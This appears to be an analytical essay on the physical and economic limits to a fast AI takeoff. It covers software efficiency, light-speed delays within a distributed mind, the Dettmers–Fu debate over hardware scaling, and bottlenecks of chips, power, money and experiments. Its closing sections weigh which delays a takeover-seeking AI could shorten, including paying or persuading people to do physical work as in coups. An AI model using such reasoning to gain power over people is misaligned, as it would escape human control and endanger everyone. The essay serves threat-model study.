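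The figure of 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6 looks too high. All the AI chips in the world in December 2026, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would need about 80 days to perform that much computation. Colossus 2 alone would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Using that number instead reduces the gap between machine and human learning from five orders of magnitude to less than four. The estimate of 10^24 FLOP for human learning may also be too low, because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure of a baby's brain.

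The weakest step is the jump from the brain to the best possible learner. It accounts for more than half of the total, and its range spans a factor of a million. One author has explained that the numbers came from asking various people how far software could improve on the brain, then having others review the answers. The full paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calls its model "extremely basic". A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion complained that 40 pages of economic modelling and simulation made these guesses look more rigorous than they were.

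Even a much lower estimate could leave room for a fast takeoff. With the smaller training run and the lowest estimate of how far software could surpass the brain, learning efficiency could still improve by nearly eight orders of magnitude. If no software could ever learn more efficiently than a brain, AI systems could still become about 5,000 times more efficient than they are now. The estimate is too uncertain to show that a software takeoff will go far, but it doesn't support the idea that software is about to run out of improvements.

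### Better software on the same machines

A software loop doesn't need new power stations. If a better algorithm does the same task with a tenth of the calculations, the same chips can do ten times as much on the same electricity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such progress could be especially rapid because it would not have to wait for manufacturing.

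Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate what a millionfold gain in software might mean. A company begins with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It ends with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000. The remaining factor of 250 makes each researcher more capable, so that it exceeds the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The company could use the same chips and the same amount of power throughout.

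Small gains of this kind are routine. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes several that did not require a larger model. An eight-billion-parameter model at first solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. It kept misspelling the names of functions it tried to look up, and matching each misspelled name to the nearest real one raised its score to 7 per cent. Correcting its habit of leaving commands unfinished raised the score to 14 per cent, and further fixes brought it to 24 per cent, about level with OpenAI's much better-known GPT-4o.

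The main objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. If a company has a fixed number of chips and every test takes a fixed amount of computing, a million researchers can run no more tests than a thousand can. Dean built this limit into his forecast for AI 2027, where the AI researchers have more ideas than the company can test.

Better algorithms partly answer the objection because they also reduce the computation that tests need. Researchers can also learn much from small tests. Dettmers's team had only 32 graphics processors when it began its work on coding agents. To find training tasks that needed little computation, the team tested several models on both a candidate task and SWE-bench, and kept the task if models that did well on one also did well on the other. After training on only 500 examples of the best such task, small models could search a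 body of code almost as well as the leading models. However, some ideas show their value only in very large models, so small tests can't replace experiments at that scale.

Training also takes time. If a new model takes three months to train, a loop that needs ten new models takes two and a half years, unless the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Changes to the software around a model, like Dettmers's fixes, avoid this wait.

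Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers it "quite plausible" that AI systems would improve very quickly once they automated AI research, and finds no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even without that feedback loop, and even if companies stopped adding computing power, AI that could replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Limits on electricity supply would not stop either process.

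### How far apart can the parts of one mind be?

In a 2018 paper on the future of machine intelligence, Koichi Takahashi distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. An AI can improve inwards, by making better use of the resources it has, or outwards, by acquiring more chips, energy and territory. Thermodynamics caps inward improvement, and the speed of light constrains outward growth because messages take longer to travel between the parts of an AI spread over a larger region.

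Takahashi described four possible long-term outcomes. Machine intelligence might reach a ceiling before it transformed the world. Many AI systems might merge into an ecosystem without clear boundaries, like the internet. Several superintelligent systems might compete without any winning. Finally, one system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He argued that signal delay makes this last outcome harder to reach, because a very large agent would tend to break up into parts that have to make decisions on their own.

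Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, the distance along the surface to the far side of the Earth. To an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, that wait would feel like about three seconds. The next table gives the same calculation for other distances and for an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person.

| One-way signal | Actual delay | At 50 times human speed | At a million times |
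|---|---|---|---|
| Across 1 km of data centre | 3.3 microseconds | 0.17 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds |
| To the far side of the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds | 19 hours |
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 1 minute | 15 days |
| From the Earth to the Sun | 8.3 minutes | 7 hours | 16 years |

A reply doubles these times, and light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre than in empty space. Even so, delays on Earth would not stop a group of AI systems from working together. For systems running at 50 times human speed, the delay would be something like that on a bad telephone line, and at a million times, like overnight post. People governed empires for centuries with letters that took months. Copies of one model may also need fewer messages, since they can often predict what the others will do. Takahashi's argument is much stronger for an AI that spans the solar system, and he accepts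 that one system could gain a decisive advantage within a region as small as the Earth.

Delay matters more inside a single mind. A nerve signal takes roughly ten milliseconds to cross a human brain. A machine that thinks a million times as fast would need signals to cross it in ten billionths of a second to keep the same delay relative to its speed of thought. Light travels three metres in that time. If a mind at human speed takes 10^14 FLOP/s, as Karnofsky estimates, the machine would need 100,000 H100s. By Roberts's figures for servers, these would give off 125 megawatts of heat and fill about 1,900 cubic metres, more than a hundred times the volume of a ball three metres across.

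Signal speed and heat therefore rule out building this mind with present chips. The heat is an engineering problem, since a machine at the Landauer limit could do the same work on about three watts. By the same reasoning, a machine running at 50 times human speed could be 60 kilometres across, and would need only five chips. Memory limits language models more tightly than distance does, to about 100 times human speed on the chips Dean imagined.

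### Dettmers's argument that hardware has stopped improving

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues instead that AI progress will run out of affordable hardware within a few years, long before the ultimate limits matter. A useful computer has to bring distant pieces of information together and combine them. Smaller transistors make combining them easier, but moving data gets steeply harder with distance. Chips keep a little memory very close to their processors and more of it further away, and the larger, more distant memory is slower even though it uses the same technology. A chipmaker could easily add more arithmetic units to a chip, but the memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

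He also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because most new ideas refine old ones. Scaling laws are a good example. In a typical one, the part of a language model's error that training can remove is proportional to C^−α, where C is the training compute and α is between 0.05 and 0.1. Halving that part takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about a thousand times as much for α = 0.1 and a million times as much for α = 0.05.

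Until recently, according to Dettmers, this growth came from cheaper chips. He thinks that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from tricks that work only once, such as calculating with 16-bit numbers, then 8-bit, then 4-bit. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and scaling to last one or two more years. In his view, a superintelligent AI would not help much, because it could not greatly speed up the development and manufacture of memory, and present AI models are already close to the best that physics allows.

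Nvidia's recent chips partly support him. The B200 performs 3.2 times as many FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers as the H100 does with 8-bit numbers, but a factor of two comes from the shorter numbers. Chipmakers can halve the length only twice more, to two bits and then one. *The Reticle Limit* (Anderson 2026), a blog post by someone who used to measure the patterns for printing chips, puts the underlying hardware improvement in a newer product, marketed as a thirtyfold leap, at 47 per cent.

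Other evidence is less favourable. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that their speed doubled every 1.44 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.69 years for 32-bit numbers. These figures measure raw speed, whereas Dettmers was discussing speed relative to price. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a reply to an earlier essay by Dettmers, argues that manufacturers could keep cutting costs even after physical limits stopped chip designs from improving.

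Dan Fu, who writes the low-level software that runs AI models on chips, replied that companies waste most of their hardware's capacity. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), his employer's summary of his essay, leading training runs often use about 20 per cent of the chips' calculating speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu added that the models people were judging had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect the effect of the newest hardware.

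Perfect use of the chips would make training five times as fast. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a fivefold gain is worth roughly eight months of progress. The gain for running models could be more than tenfold, worth over a year of progress, but chips that wait for data from memory will never reach full speed. Using the spare capacity Fu identifies would only postpone the limit Dettmers describes, by a year or two at most.

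Dettmers and Fu debated this in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI agents had become very useful. Fu said that agents could now help with even the hardest part of his work, writing the code that makes chips run efficiently. In September, Dettmers wrote in *dlab Open Source Week* (2026) that agents had cut research projects from a year to weeks or sometimes days. He thinks the hard part is now combining many easy projects into something valuable. But a speed-up this large in AI research is what the software loop needs, and it doesn't depend on better chips.

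He allowed two years for scaling, and one has passed. The world's AI computing grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, and its capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, partly because chipmakers improved memory, which he considers the main obstacle. He may still be right that each further gain will cost more. That would slow the growth of computing, but it wouldn't show that AI had reached the highest ability that people can afford to build.

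### What holds AI companies back in 2026

If a takeoff needs many more chips, it can go only as fast as the chip industry grows. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about two years and five months, and a thousandfold increase takes a little over seven years. Several constraints keep the industry from growing faster.

Electricity is the limit people discuss most. Another year of 2.6-fold growth would add about 58 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's efficiency, these would need 49 gigawatts before cooling, over one and a half times New York State's peak demand. New connections to an overloaded grid can take several years. But power is a small part of the cost of computing. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip and its share of the server use about $3,000 of electricity in four years, compared with Dean's purchase price of $40,000. So a company in a hurry can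 afford its own generators, even if their electricity costs several times as much. The largest single site has grown about fifteenfold in a little over two years, so power has not stopped the biggest projects so far.

Chip production is harder to speed up. geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, says that a factory takes three months to make a chip. geohot is George Hotz, whose company sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he writes from experience about suppliers sending the wrong part and chips warping in the oven. If orders exceed what existing factories can fill, manufacturers have to build new ones, which usually takes two to four years. Fast memory and advanced packaging have the same supply problem.

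Money will become scarce later. A dollar buys about 1.5 times more computing each year, so for computing to grow 2.6-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. At that growth rate, it would reach a tenth of the world's economic output in four or five years, and investors and governments seem unlikely to go much further unless AI has made the economy far larger.

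Physical experiments may be the slowest step for an AI that needs new weapons, materials or robots. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects more from AI than almost anyone in this debate, but he has said that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). A cell that divides once a day takes 20 days to become a million cells, however quickly the experimenter thinks. A good theory can reduce the number of experiments, and robots can run many at once, but some experiments can't start until the previous one has produced a result.

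Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI could become but have barely considered how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a year or two of superhuman AI research could produce molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI proposes choosing one such technology, assuming a certain number of AI workers, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. One of its suggested assumptions is that a remote worker runs on a single H100, in which case today's chips could run about 36 million workers. Until someone does this calculation for a technology that a takeover needs, both "a year or two" and "several decades" are guesses.

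### Which delays could an AI shorten?

One of Hotz's examples is the three weeks a cargo ship takes to bring parts from China. He says no amount of intelligence makes the ship go faster, but a customer can pay for air freight. Most of the delays in the table can similarly be shortened by paying for a faster option. The figures are rough estimates based on present practice, and many of the delays can overlap, so a project waits only for the slowest of those, not their sum.

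| Constraint | Law of nature? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Yes | Under a second per message on Earth |
| Landauer limit | Yes, for computers that erase bits | None until chips are millions of times more efficient |
| Training a new model | No | Weeks to months |
| Making a chip in an existing factory | Partly, since some steps need time | About 3 months |
| Power for a large site | No | Months with its own generators, years with a slow grid connection |
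| Building a chip factory | No | 2 to 4 years |
| Tenfold growth in AI computing | No | About 2.4 years at the present rate |
| Money | No | None for 4 or 5 years at the present rate |
| Experiments on materials and living things | Partly | Days to years for each |

The delays that last years come from construction and some experiments, and an AI that could manage with existing chips and technology would avoid nearly all of them. Hotz writes that "you cannot take over the world with tokens", but an AI that produces only text can still pay or persuade people to do physical work. That work would go at the speed of those people, which is slow compared with the AI's thinking but has been fast enough for many coups.

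Abundant robots could shorten the construction delays as well. In the only public study of this kind that Epoch AI knows of, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for robots to build and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Growing from today's 43 gigawatts to all the sunlight that reaches Earth would take 22 doublings, or less than two years at four weeks each. Dettmers doubts that the robots will come soon, because he thinks the physical-world data they learn from is too expensive to collect. If he is right, robots that can build power stations unaided will arrive long after AI systems that can design the stations.
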